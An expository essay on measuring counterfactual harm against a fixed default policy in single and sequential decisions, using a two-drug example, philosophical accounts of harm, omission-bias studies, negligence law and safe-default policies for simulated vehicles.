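# Measuring harm against a fixed default policy in sequential decisions

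## What it means to measure harm against a default policy

Decision theorists who work with causal models measure the harm a decision does to a person by comparing what happened to her with what would have happened if the decision-maker had done something else. Nobody observes the second outcome, and "something else" is vague until someone specifies the alternative. A common remedy is to fix a default action in advance, such as giving no treatment, and compare every other action with it. When there is a sequence of decisions, a default policy replaces the single default action. The policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation that can arise. The comparison comes from moral and legal philosophy, and the methods for computing it come from the statistics of cause and effect.

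### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) introduces the problem with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A doctor has two drugs. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in all. Treatment 2 saves 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that the doctor cannot foresee.

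The two drugs have the same survival rate. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They give no data for this, but their explanation is that some of the people who die after treatment 2 would have lived without it, which is not true of anyone who dies after treatment 1.

The example illustrates most of the vocabulary of decision theory. The decision-maker, or agent, is the doctor, though it could also be a program that recommends drugs. An action is one of the agent's options, which here are no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The state is the situation in which the agent acts, such as the patient's condition and medical history. It comes before the action, so the action cannot change it. The outcome is what follows the action, here survival or death.

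A utility function assigns a number to how good each outcome is for the patient. The simplest choice is 1 for survival and 0 for death. These numbers express the patient's preferences, and the agent may have a different goal or not know those preferences. Expected utility is the average of the numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. It is 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with either drug, so each drug raises it by 0.3. Statisticians call this difference the average treatment effect. Rules for picking the best drug commonly maximise it, and because it is the same for both drugs, these rules don't favour treatment 1.

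### The comparative account of harm

The doctors' preference fits what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh describes a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal and collects a bonus for it. The injury harms her in one respect, but she may be better off overall for having scored. The rest of this subject builds on a measure of overall harm, so the utility function has to include everything that matters to the person before the comparison starts.

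In *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, Feinberg (1986) analyzed what "harm" means so that he could assess John Stuart Mill's principle that preventing harm to others is the only legitimate reason for a criminal prohibition. He tested his analysis on hard cases, especially lawsuits over negligence that took place before the victim's birth. In a note, he suggested changing the counterfactual condition to require that the victim's interest be in a worse state than it would be if the other person had acted as he should have. This revision compares the person's act with a particular alternative act, rather than with the mere absence of the act, and so comes close to using a default.

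Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, answers five standing objections to the account and argues that its comparisons shift with context, as "what would have happened if" sentences generally do. Richens and colleagues cite Feinberg, Klocksiem and Matthew Hanser's *The Metaphysics of Harm* (2008) for their definition. Citing Hanser is a little misleading, since he proposes a rival account. On his event-based account, a person suffers harm when she loses some quantity of a basic good, or when something prevents her from receiving such a good. Richens and colleagues object in an appendix that this account identifies when a person has suffered harm but not what caused it, so it would treat a death from the disease and a death from the doctor's drug alike.

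Two other views help show what the comparative account leaves out. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, contrasts it with a historical view, on which harm means ending up worse off than before. A patient who takes treatment 1 and dies is worse off than she was last week, but the drug made no difference to that, and comparing her condition before and after does not show this. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes the comparative account as one of the two most prominent, alongside a causal account on which an event harms someone by causing her to be in a bad state. The allergic reaction to treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100. A causal account could plausibly count all 20 as harmed, while the comparative account counts only those who would otherwise have lived.

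The phrase "had the agent not performed it" doesn't specify what the agent would have done instead. If the doctor had not given treatment 2, would she have given treatment 1, or nothing? The answer changes who would have lived. Alastair Norcross concludes from the general form of this problem that no act harms a person in an absolute sense. He thinks an act can only leave a person worse off than a specified alternative would have. Eggleston defends the standard view against him in *Some Acts Really Harm*. Measuring harm against a default fits Norcross's view, at least in practice, because someone must choose the default before the question has an answer. They must also supply a causal model, a utility function and, in some cases, a choice of which causal routes to count. For now, the default is no treatment.

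### Structural causal models

We can't determine who would have lived from survival rates alone. We need a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable that gives its value based on its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms represent unobserved factors and are the only source of randomness in the model, so their values and the agent's action together determine the outcome.

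An intervention on such a model sets the action to a chosen value, whatever would normally have led to it, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Running the model over all values of the noise then gives the survival rate under that action. A counterfactual outcome instead concerns a particular patient, and is computed by changing only the action while keeping that patient's noise values, as far as the evidence reveals them.

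For the treatment example, Richens and colleagues use three hidden yes-or-no traits, which might be genetic and which occur independently of one another. Half of all patients are robust to the disease (probability 0.5). Some are resistant to treatment 1 (0.4), and some are allergic to treatment 2 (0.2). Three rules then settle every case:

- An untreated patient lives if she is robust.
- A patient on treatment 1 lives if she is robust or is not resistant.
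- A patient on treatment 2 lives if she is not allergic.

Multiplying the probabilities gives eight kinds of patient. In a group of 100 they would appear, on average, in these numbers:

| Robust to the disease | Resistant to treatment 1 | Allergic to treatment 2 | Patients per 100 | With no treatment | With treatment 1 | With treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | lives | lives | dies |
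| yes | yes | no | 16 | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6 | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | no | no | 24 | lives | lives | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4 | dies | dies | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16 | dies | dies | lives |
| no | no | yes | 6 | dies | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24 | dies | lives | lives |

The last three columns add up to 50, 80 and 80 survivors, matching the rates at the start of the example. The harm appears when we compare outcomes within each row. Treatment 2 kills 10 patients who would have lived untreated (the 4 and the 6 who are both robust and allergic) and 10 whom the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 kills no one who would have lived untreated.

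A clinical trial can estimate the column totals, because it gives different treatments to different people. It cannot fill in the rows, because nobody both takes the drug and goes without it. If the allergy affected only patients who were not robust, all three survival rates would stay the same, but treatment 2 would harm no one. The model's conclusion about harm therefore depends on the assumption that the three traits are independent. The section on estimation discusses how far data can replace that assumption.

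### The formula for harm and benefit

Richens and colleagues turn the comparative account into a number as follows. Let *a* be the action the agent took, *x* the state, *y* the outcome and *U* the person's utility. Let *ā* be the default action, *Y(ā)* the outcome there would have been under it, and *y\** any particular value that this outcome might have had. The harm, given all that has happened, is

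h(a, x, y) = Σ P( Y(ā) = y\* | a, x, y ) × max{ 0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y) }

where the sum runs over every possible *y\** (an integral replaces it when outcomes vary continuously). In words: take each outcome the default might have produced, ask how much better off the person would have been with it, count zero if she would have been no better off, and weight the answer by how probable that outcome is in the light of what actually happened.

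Suppose a patient received treatment 2 and died. Her death shows that she was allergic, but not whether she was robust, because the traits are independent. The chance that she would have lived untreated is therefore still 0.5. Living would have been worth 1 to her and dying is worth 0, so the harm is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. She either would have lived without the drug or would have died anyway, and the 0.5 is an average over those two possibilities, given the evidence. A patient who died after treatment 1 must have been resistant and not robust. That patient would also have died untreated, so the harm is exactly zero.

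Expected harm is the average harm over an action's possible outcomes, calculated before the outcome is known. Under treatment 2, one patient in five dies, with a harm of 0.5, and the rest survive, with a harm of 0, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0. These figures match the 10 patients and the 0 patients in the table.

The measure distinguishes between the two drugs only because it cuts harm off at zero. Without the cut-off, each patient saved by treatment 2 would count as a harm of minus 1. Treatment 2 saves 40 patients in 100 (the 16 and the 24 who are neither robust nor allergic) and kills 10 who would otherwise have lived, so its average harm would be 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died and kills none, so its average would also be −0.3, and the measure would just be the treatment effect with its sign reversed. The cut-off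 also has to apply to each possible case before averaging. Averaging first and then applying the cut-off would give both drugs a harm of zero, since both do better than no treatment on average.

Swapping the two utilities inside the brackets gives the benefit, which is the amount by which the person is better off than under the default, or zero if she is not better off. Expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2.

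Any action has zero harm and zero benefit when it serves as its own default, because the two outcomes being compared are the same. This does not show that the default is harmless. Richens and colleagues compare it to measuring a drug's effect against the same drug, which gives zero however potent the drug is.

### How harm and benefit add up to expected utility

Harm and benefit together account for the whole difference that an action makes to expected utility. Richens and colleagues prove the following equation, in which E stands for the average:

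E[benefit of a] − E[harm of a] = E[utility of a] − E[utility of ā]

To prove this, let *u* be a person's utility under the action and *v* her utility under the default. If *u* is larger, the benefit is *u* − *v* and the harm is zero. If *v* is larger, the benefit is zero and the harm is *v* − *u*. Either way, benefit minus harm equals *u* − *v*. Averaging over the noise preserves this equality, so expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility.

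The last step assumes that the average of *v* over people who took action *a* equals the average for people under the default. That holds if no hidden factor influences both the agent's choice of action and the patient's outcome. If doctors tended to give treatment 2 to patients who looked robust, and the record did not show this, those patients would have done better than average even without treatment, and the equation would fail for the recorded figures.

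| | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Gain in expected utility over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An agent that maximises expected utility cannot tell the two drugs apart because it uses only the right-hand column. By the equation, raising an action's benefit and harm by the same amount leaves that column unchanged, so the agent will accept any amount of additional harm that comes with an equal amount of additional benefit. To account for the difference, an agent needs the two middle columns separately, and calculating those requires the causal model.

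### From one decision to a sequence

Much of medicine involves a series of choices. A psychiatrist treating depression picks a drug, sees the patient again some weeks later, and adjusts the dose or changes the drug based on what she finds. In a sequential decision problem like this one, the agent acts several times, and each action can change the situation it faces next. A single default action is no longer enough, because an action that is a sensible reference for a newly diagnosed patient may not be sensible for a patient halfway through a course of medication.

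The default therefore becomes a policy, a rule that says what to do in each state. A policy is deterministic if it specifies one action per state and stochastic if it draws the action at random with stated probabilities. "Never treat" is a deterministic policy, and so is a clinical guideline that prescribes nothing for a stable patient and treatment 1 for a deteriorating one. If the guideline is the default, leaving a stable patient untreated has zero harm because that is the default action. Leaving a deteriorating patient untreated departs from the default, so we compare it with what treatment 1 would have done for her.

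Richens and colleagues develop their theory for single decisions and only sketch this extension, in an appendix. They write the default as *ā(s)*, the treatment that standardised rules would give to a patient in state *s*. The outcome of an action is now the next state, *s′*, and a reward *R* replaces utility as the measure of how good that step was. The harm of a step is then

h(a, s, s′) = Σ P( S′(ā(s)) = s\* | a, s, s′ ) × max{ 0, R(ā(s), s, s\*) − R(a, s, s′) }

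where *S′(ā(s))* is the next state the default would have led to and *s\** runs over the values it might have had. Term by term it is the single-decision formula again, with the default looked up afresh for each state. Both sides of the comparison begin from *s*, the state that the agent's own earlier actions have helped to bring about, even if a patient on the default policy from the start would never have reached it.

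## Why the default is usually fixed, and why it is often no treatment

The treatment example used "no treatment" as its default without much argument. That default has three properties that are easy to confuse: the analyst chose it before seeing any outcomes, it is deterministic, meaning it assigns one action to each state, and that action is to do nothing. A "fixed" default can mean one with either of the first two properties, and neither implies inaction.

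| Default | Set in advance? | Deterministic? | Inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat anyone | yes | yes | yes |
| Give nothing to stable patients and treatment 1 to deteriorating ones | yes | yes | for stable patients only |
| Toss a coin between no treatment and treatment 2 | yes | no | half the time |
| Whatever the doctor names once she has seen the outcome | no | not necessarily | not necessarily |

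### Setting the default in advance

If a doctor could choose the default that her harm is measured against, she could lower her measured harm without treating anyone differently. Suppose she gives treatment 2 to 100 patients and 20 of them die, which is the average. Measured against a default of no treatment, the expected harm is 0.1 per patient. If she can then declare that treatment 2 was the default all along, the expected harm drops to zero, even though the same number of patients died. If the hospital defines its default as whatever its doctors usually do, she might not even have to declare anything, because prescribing treatment 2 often enough will make it the default.

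Actions also need to be measured against the same default to be compared. If the default is always no treatment, the same 0.5 is subtracted from every action's expected utility, so their ranking doesn't change. But suppose the doctor measures treatment 1 against no treatment and treatment 2 against itself. Treatment 1 then shows a gain of 0.3 and treatment 2 a gain of zero, although both save 80 patients in 100. Both harm scores are zero, which hides the difference between the drugs.

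A clinical guideline that depends on the patient's state still counts as set in advance if the agent cannot rewrite it. In a sequential decision problem, this only partly protects the default from the agent's influence, because the agent's earlier actions affect which recommendation applies.

Some definitions avoid naming a default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions, and counts harm when the action that is better on average is worse for a particular person. The measured harm still depends on which two actions someone compares. Richens and colleagues mention another option, taking the largest harm over all possible defaults, but they find this undesirable in every example they explore.

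### Why a deterministic default has zero harm

Richens and colleagues prove as a lemma that a default action has zero expected harm relative to itself, and the proof shows where determinism comes in. The expected harm of taking the default action *ā* in state *x* is

E[h | ā, x] = Σ P( Y(ā) = y\*, Y = y | ā, x ) × max{ 0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(ā, x, y) }

where *Y* is the actual outcome and the sum runs over all pairs of *y\** and *y*. The agent did take the default action, so *Y* is the same variable as *Y(ā)*. The probability in the formula is therefore the probability that *Y(ā)* equals *y\** and also equals *y*. A patient with given noise values has only one outcome under one action, so this probability is zero whenever *y\** and *y* differ. In the terms that remain, the two are equal, and the difference in utility is U(ā, x, y) − U(ā, x, y), which is zero. Every term vanishes, and so does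 the sum.

The argument uses no facts about drugs or diseases, so it holds in every structural causal model and for every utility function, as long as *ā* is the same action on both sides of the comparison.

The agent can therefore satisfy any limit on expected harm by choosing the default, which causes zero harm. Richens and colleagues also use the lemma to prove that an agent maximising expected utility will choose needlessly harmful actions in some environments. They construct a choice between the default and another action with the same expected utility, and the lemma guarantees that the default causes no harm.

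### What a random default does to the measure

Suppose a hospital's default is to toss a coin for each patient, giving no treatment on heads and treatment 2 on tails. A doctor follows this policy exactly. To measure her harm we need the outcome under the default, and one way to get it is to toss the coin again. The two tosses are independent, so four combinations are equally likely:

| The actual toss gives | The second toss gives | Patients per 100 who die but would have lived | Expected harm |
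|---|---|---|---|
| no treatment | no treatment | 0 | 0 |
| no treatment | treatment 2 | 40 | 0.4 |
| treatment 2 | no treatment | 10 | 0.1 |
| treatment 2 | treatment 2 | 0 | 0 |

The 40 patients in the second row are neither robust nor allergic, so they die without treatment but would have lived on treatment 2. The doctor has followed the default exactly, but her harm score relative to it is the average over the four rows, (0 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.125.

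With this default, no option has zero harm. An action's score is its average harm against the two actions that the coin might pick. Treating nobody scores (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2. Giving everyone treatment 1 scores (0 + 0.16)/2 = 0.08, since 16 of every 100 patients would die on treatment 1 but live on treatment 2. Giving everyone treatment 2 scores (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05. A hospital that capped expected harm at 0.04 would rule out every option, including its own policy, and a doctor could lower her score by giving everyone treatment 2 instead of following the policy.

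The equation connecting harm, benefit and expected utility still holds. The coin-toss policy also has an expected benefit of 0.125, because either toss may be the lucky one, and this benefit cancels the expected harm.

The harm is zero again if both sides of the comparison share one coin toss. The toss is then another noise variable, and a counterfactual outcome keeps the noise values of the actual case, so the coin lands the same way and the patient gets the same treatment in both. The lemma therefore applies again.

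This works only if the doctor and the default use the coin in the same way. Suppose a second doctor gives treatment 2 on heads and nothing on tails. She gives treatment 2 to half her patients, as the default does, so nobody could distinguish the two policies from records of prescriptions and deaths. But each of her patients gets the opposite of what the default would have given, so the harm is (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. The same statistical policy can therefore score 0, 0.125 or 0.25, depending on how someone models the coin.

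Richens and colleagues say their definition extends trivially to random defaults with a soft intervention, which replaces the equation for the action with a rule that can be random, instead of with a single value. The harm can then be computed, but only after someone has decided whether the rule uses a fresh random draw or the one behind the actual action. I think this extension therefore provides the notation but leaves open what to measure. With a fresh draw, the lemma fails, and any proof that relies on it needs reworking. Richens and colleagues don't work through a random default, and their sketch for sequential problems specifies a deterministic one.

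The choice matters in practice because clinicians vary. Suppose half the doctors at a hospital would leave a patient untreated and half would give her treatment 2. If the rota had already assigned the patient a doctor, it is natural to keep that doctor in the comparison, and a doctor who acts as usual then has zero harm. Drawing a second doctor at random for the comparison instead shows that one patient in eight dies who would have lived under the second doctor. A patient might want to know this about a hospital, but it would be odd to hold it against a doctor who followed the policy. The variation may also not be random, since a doctor may treat someone because of a symptom that the record omits. Using a written guideline that names one action per state as the default avoids these problems, but it means comparing some patients with care that they would never have received.

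### Why no treatment is a common choice

In medicine, the main argument for using no treatment as the default is that it separates deaths caused by the treatment from deaths caused by the disease, which a simple count of deaths does not. If treatment 1 were the default instead, the harm of treatment 2 would rise from 0.1 to 0.16, because it would also include 6 patients per 100 who would have died untreated but whom treatment 1 would have saved.

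The separation isn't perfect, because the comparison leaves out the 10 patients whom treatment 2 kills but whom the disease would have killed anyway.

The same reasoning applies outside medicine. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages an investment for a woman called Alice. Their default is inaction, which here means leaving her investment unchanged rather than withdrawing it. If the assistant multiplies her investment by 20 and the market falls, a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. The harm is $1,900, because Alice would have lost $100 under the default.

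A default of no treatment also matches a common way of testing drugs. In a placebo-controlled trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with patients who take an inert substitute. Richens and colleagues suggest that people who ask about the harm of a medicine often have this comparison in mind. In their application, they compare doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole with a dose of zero.

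The analogy supports the choice of default, but a trial compares death rates, not counterfactual harm. By that comparison, neither drug in the treatment example raises the risk of death. Richens and colleagues say that connecting harm with risk requires assuming counterfactual independence, which means that a patient's outcome on the drug is no evidence of how she would have fared without it. On that assumption, half the patients who die on either drug would have lived untreated, and both drugs have a harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This is correct for treatment 2, because the allergy is independent of robustness, but wrong for treatment 1, which kills nobody who would have lived, so the assumption hides the difference between the drugs that the measure is supposed to detect.

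Control groups sometimes receive some form of treatment. Richens and colleagues imagine a trial in which the participants who don't get the drug receive additional care. Comparing the two groups directly then mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of missing that care. To isolate the drug's effect, they exclude the causal path that runs through the additional care.

### Omission bias and the case against inaction

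When inaction is the default, doing nothing counts as zero harm, however many people die as a result. Richens and colleagues accept this for a bystander with no duty of care, who in their view fails to benefit the patient rather than harming her, though they add that failing to benefit her may also be reprehensible. The zero-harm result is harder to accept for a doctor who can offer only treatment 2. If she leaves 100 patients untreated, 50 die and her expected harm is zero. Treating them reduces the deaths to 20 but raises her expected harm to 0.1 per patient, so a doctor who cared only about minimising harm would treat nobody.

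Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful actions. Experiments on it give some reason to distrust the intuition that inaction is the natural reference point. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people about vaccinating a hypothetical child. Subjects were reluctant when the vaccine could cause death, even if the disease was much more likely to. They were even more reluctant when the vaccine deaths fell within a risk group, although the overall probability of such deaths was the same and nobody could test for membership. Patients allergic to treatment 2 are a risk group of this kind, so the same effect could explain part of the preference for treatment 1 that Richens and colleagues attribute to doctors.

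Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested the distinction between harmful actions and harmful omissions with scenarios that kept intentions, motives and consequences constant. In one, John, a tennis player, is about to face a much stronger opponent who is allergic to cayenne pepper. John either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing while his opponent orders it. Subjects often rated the omission as less immoral than the action.

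Critics objected that subjects in such studies saw both versions of a scenario and might have been reacting to the contrast. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) therefore showed each of their 313 participants only one version in a preregistered replication, *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*. Participants still rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful inaction, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and assigned more responsibility for them, by 0.40 to 0.53. However, they expected slightly more regret after inaction.

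A preregistered meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average difference between action and inaction of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). There were some signs of publication bias, but the effect survived most corrections for it. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. That is awkward for a decision rule with an inaction default, because the rule would take an asymmetry that people show mostly when they assign blame and apply it to choices.

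None of this proves that the distinction between acting and not acting is a mistake. *Reluctance to vaccinate* describes the bias as overgeneralizing the distinction to a case where it is irrelevant. This seems most convincing when one person faces both risks and cares only about surviving, as with the vaccine or treatment 2. *The Omission Strategy* proposes instead that people prefer omissions because of the way they condemn each other's actions. On that view, a doctor might withhold treatment 2 to avoid blame, which could be sensible for her but bad for her patients.

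In a structural causal model, no treatment is one value of the action variable, with its own rule for who lives. It has special status only when someone makes it the default. Spranca and colleagues found that lenient ratings of omissions were associated with the belief that omissions do not cause outcomes. Yet in the treatment model, withholding treatment 1 makes the difference between life and death for 30 patients in 100.

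Richens and colleagues call the default "merely a comparative baseline" and do not claim that it is the right thing to do. They are replying to an objection from Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who propose a rival definition of harm. They give the example of a doctor who has no access to treatment 1. Treatment 2 may then be the morally preferable choice, although its expected harm is still 0.1.

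Choosing the default still involves moral judgment. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. They make keeping the clubs the default because Alice has no ethical obligation to give them away, so she does Bob no harm. If she were a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, they would make handing over the clubs the default, and keeping them would harm him.

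## Choosing the default policy

Any of the three options in the treatment example could be the default. Changing the default alters the harm figures a great deal, although the patients, the drugs and the deaths stay the same. The table gives the expected harm of each option against four baselines, the last of which is whichever option would have been best for the individual patient.

| Baseline | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
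|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Best option for each patient | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Richens and colleagues report the harm of the two drugs against no treatment. The other entries come from counting patients in their model. Take the harm of treatment 2 relative to treatment 1. This is the probability that a patient dies on treatment 2 and would have lived on treatment 1. She dies on treatment 2 if she is allergic. She lives on treatment 1 unless she is both resistant to it and not robust. The traits are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

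E[h] = P(allergic) × (1 − P(not robust) × P(resistant)) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.16

Each of the three options is harmless against at least one baseline. Treatment 1 harms nobody relative to no treatment, but relative to treatment 2 it harms the 16 patients in 100 who are resistant, not robust and not allergic. Leaving patients untreated ranges from no harm to the most harm of the three options, depending on the baseline. The ranking of the two drugs also depends on the baseline. Treatment 2 does more harm than treatment 1 against the first two baselines, less when it is itself the default, and the same amount against the best option.

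The two drugs are equally harmful relative to each other because they save the same number of people. Switching all patients from one drug to the other saves 16 in 100, but a different 16 die.

The two drugs tie in the bottom row for a different reason. No option can beat the best one, so expected benefit against this baseline is always zero. Expected harm is the best attainable survival rate minus the option's survival rate. Only 4 patients in 100 die whatever the doctor does, so expected harm is 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16 for both drugs. This baseline therefore ranks options exactly as expected utility does, and ranks the two drugs equally. A doctor also couldn't follow it, because she can't see the traits that determine which option is best. Richens and colleagues allow that it may suit a doctor who can see them. A later section discusses a rival definition of harm that builds in a similar worst-case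 comparison.

### Duty and the standard of care

Withholding treatment is a sensible default for measuring a drug's dangers. It is useless for assessing a complaint that a doctor failed to act, because every failure to treat has zero harm when measured against it.

Richens and colleagues call a standard clinical policy the natural comparison for negligent medical decisions. Suppose the guidelines require treatment 1, but the doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. Her death shows that she was not robust, so she would have lived on treatment 1 unless she was resistant to it, and the harm is 0.6. If the person who fails to treat her is a bystander with no duty of care, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero.

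| Who leaves the patient untreated | Default | Harm, given that she died |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander with no duty of care | No treatment | 0 |
| A doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| A doctor whose guidelines require treatment 2 | Treatment 2 | 0.8 |

The patient, the omission and the death are the same in every row. Only the duty differs.

Philosophers know a simpler version as the omission problem, which Richens and colleagues take from Ben Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012). In the standard example, Alice keeps a set of golf clubs she could have given to Bob. Under the plain comparative account, she harms Bob, although most people would say she merely fails to benefit him. In the model, the action is 1 if Alice hands over the clubs and 0 if she keeps them, and Bob's utility equals the action. If Alice is a friend, the default is 0, so keeping the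 clubs does no harm. If she is a shop clerk whom Bob has already paid, the default is 1, and keeping them does a harm of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The model's equations are the same in both cases, and only the default reflects Alice's obligation.

Using duty to set the default handles the omission problem, but harm then can't explain the duty. Someone who argues that the clerk must hand over the clubs because keeping them would harm Bob has already assumed that conclusion in choosing the default. Feinberg's amended condition, which compares an act with what the person should have done, has the same limitation. When the default depends on duty, people can also agree on every medical fact and still disagree about the harm. If an off-duty doctor on a train leaves a patient untreated, the measured harm could be 0 or 0.6, depending on what the doctor owed the patient.

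Tort law makes this dependence on duty explicit. A negligence claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that reasonable care would have prevented her injury. The court therefore compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful, even if the defendant could have avoided the situation by staying at home. A breach of duty is not enough by itself. In the treatment example, 50 in 100 patients die untreated, and 20 of those 50 would also have died on treatment 1. A doctor who withheld treatment 1 breached the duty to all 50, but the breach made no difference to those 20.

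Unlike the harm formula, courts usually ask whether reasonable care would more likely than not have prevented the injury, and if so they treat the causal link as established. The untreated patient had a 0.6 chance of living on treatment 1, which meets that standard. If the chance had been 0.4, the formula would give a harm of 0.4, but her family's claim would usually fail. The formula uses the probability itself because it is meant to average over many patients, whereas a court has to decide one case.

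The standard of care can also be a poor default, because the guidelines may be bad. If they prescribe treatment 2, a doctor who follows them has zero harm. A doctor who gives treatment 1 instead has an expected harm of 0.16, even though treatment 1 is the safer choice when measured against no treatment.

### Existing practice and the person's own choice

A hospital considering replacing its doctors' prescribing decisions with a program may care less about guidelines than about which patients would end up worse off than they are now. In that case, existing practice is the natural default. It is also practical, because the doctors already follow it and the hospital has records of how their patients fared.

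If existing practice is poor, making it the default hides this. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates harm rates for HIV treatment using 8,916 synthetic patients, each measured monthly over five years. The harm rate is the share of cases in which a patient does worse than she would have done under a reference treatment. Existing practice had an estimated harm rate of 0.383. Choosing treatments at random had a lower rate, 0.339, and a slightly better average outcome, 3.360 against 3.345. Because the patients are synthetic, these numbers are weak evidence about HIV clinics. They still illustrate the problem, because a hospital that measured harm against its own practice would have found that practice's harm rate to be zero.

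When the agent acts on someone's behalf, the default is what that person would have chosen. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80 in the market, and her return is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her assistant could cancel the investment and return the $80. If her own choice is the default, cancelling harms her whenever the investment would have returned more than $80, and the expected harm is about $51. The expression in their appendix gives $31 because it uses the wrong sign for the $20 difference between the mean return and the $80 she gets back. If holding cash were the default, leaving the money in the market would harm her whenever it returned less than $80, and the expected harm would be about $31.

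Using Alice's own choice as the default fits a complaint she might have. Richens and colleagues imagine the assistant overriding a bet of hers that would have paid off. She may mind that loss more than an equal loss from a falling market or her own mistake. But people sometimes make terrible choices, and under this default, an assistant that talks Alice out of a reckless bet harms her whenever the bet would have won. Her choice may also depend on the assistant. If she always follows its advice, there may be no independent choice to use as a default.

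### A designated safe policy

Inaction is rarely a sensible default for a moving vehicle. A driver who doesn't touch the pedals or the wheel will hit whatever is in front of her, so almost any reaction looks harmless by comparison. Engineers can instead use a policy designed for safety as the default, and count a collision as harm only if that policy would have avoided it or made it less severe.

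Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, take this approach with simulated vehicles that learn by trial and error. They assume that the vehicle has a default policy for avoiding violations of a safety constraint, such as keeping clear of obstacles. If the policy can't prevent a violation, it should make the violation less severe, for example by braking to soften an impact. Designers can write the policy by hand, compute it from the vehicle's dynamics, or train it to imitate examples of safe behaviour.

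The experiments use two simple defaults. A rover in a U-shaped corridor brakes as hard as it can and steers towards the middle. A tractor-trailer manoeuvring into a parking space brakes as hard as it can and keeps its wheels at their current angle. Such a default is useful mainly because it separates collisions that the vehicle caused from collisions that nobody could have prevented from that position. In the tractor-trailer simulation, even the default would break the constraint from 22% of the random starting positions, so penalising the vehicle for all of those violations would make little sense.

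Hard braking is not always the safest response. Vaskov and colleagues randomly initialized 20,000 simulated vehicles and recorded how often a learned policy kept to the safety constraint where the default of hard braking broke it. This "discovery rate" was between 0.01 and 0.03 for the rover and between 0.06 and 0.09 for the tractor-trailer, depending on the training method. They attribute the tractor-trailer's higher rate to its higher speed and to a default that was further from the best available, and say that adding evasive steering to the default would reduce the rate. This gap affects the harm score, because a truck that hits an obstacle it could have steered around has done no harm relative to braking if braking would have led to an equally severe collision.

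Vaskov and colleagues also considered using a default utility, a fixed level below which an outcome counts as bad. They think a default policy suits moving systems better, because in practice designers would have to calculate that level from the vehicle's possible states, actions and dynamics anyway.

### The less aggressive of two actions

Suppose a patient could have surgery or medication. There may be no agreed standard of care, but surgery is clearly more drastic, so it seems reasonable to ask whether it left her worse off than medication would have. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* generalises this idea to any set of ordered actions. A person suffers harm if she does worse under a higher-ranked action than she would have under a lower-ranked one. The analyst ranks the actions in advance, for instance by how severe or costly they are. In the paper's education example, expulsion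 ranks above detention, and detention above tutoring.

Suppose four patients are each treated twice, with either surgery or medication, and medication is the default. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, with 18 from the first round and 12 from the second. But in each round, two of the four patients do worse than they would have with medication, so the harm rate is one half. Giving everyone surgery in the first round and medication in the second lowers the total to 29 and halves the average harm rate to one quarter.

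Who counts as harmed depends on the order of the actions, which the paper describes in two ways that can conflict. Its introduction ranks actions by severity or cost, while its formal definition ranks them by how well they perform on average. The paper's cancer example lists surgery, chemotherapy and conservative medication in order of decreasing aggressiveness, and cites a study in which surgery did not improve survival and worsened many patients' quality of life. If surgery isn't better on average, it doesn't rank above medication under the formal definition, so the patients it damages don't count as harmed relative to medication, even though the example was meant to draw attention to them.

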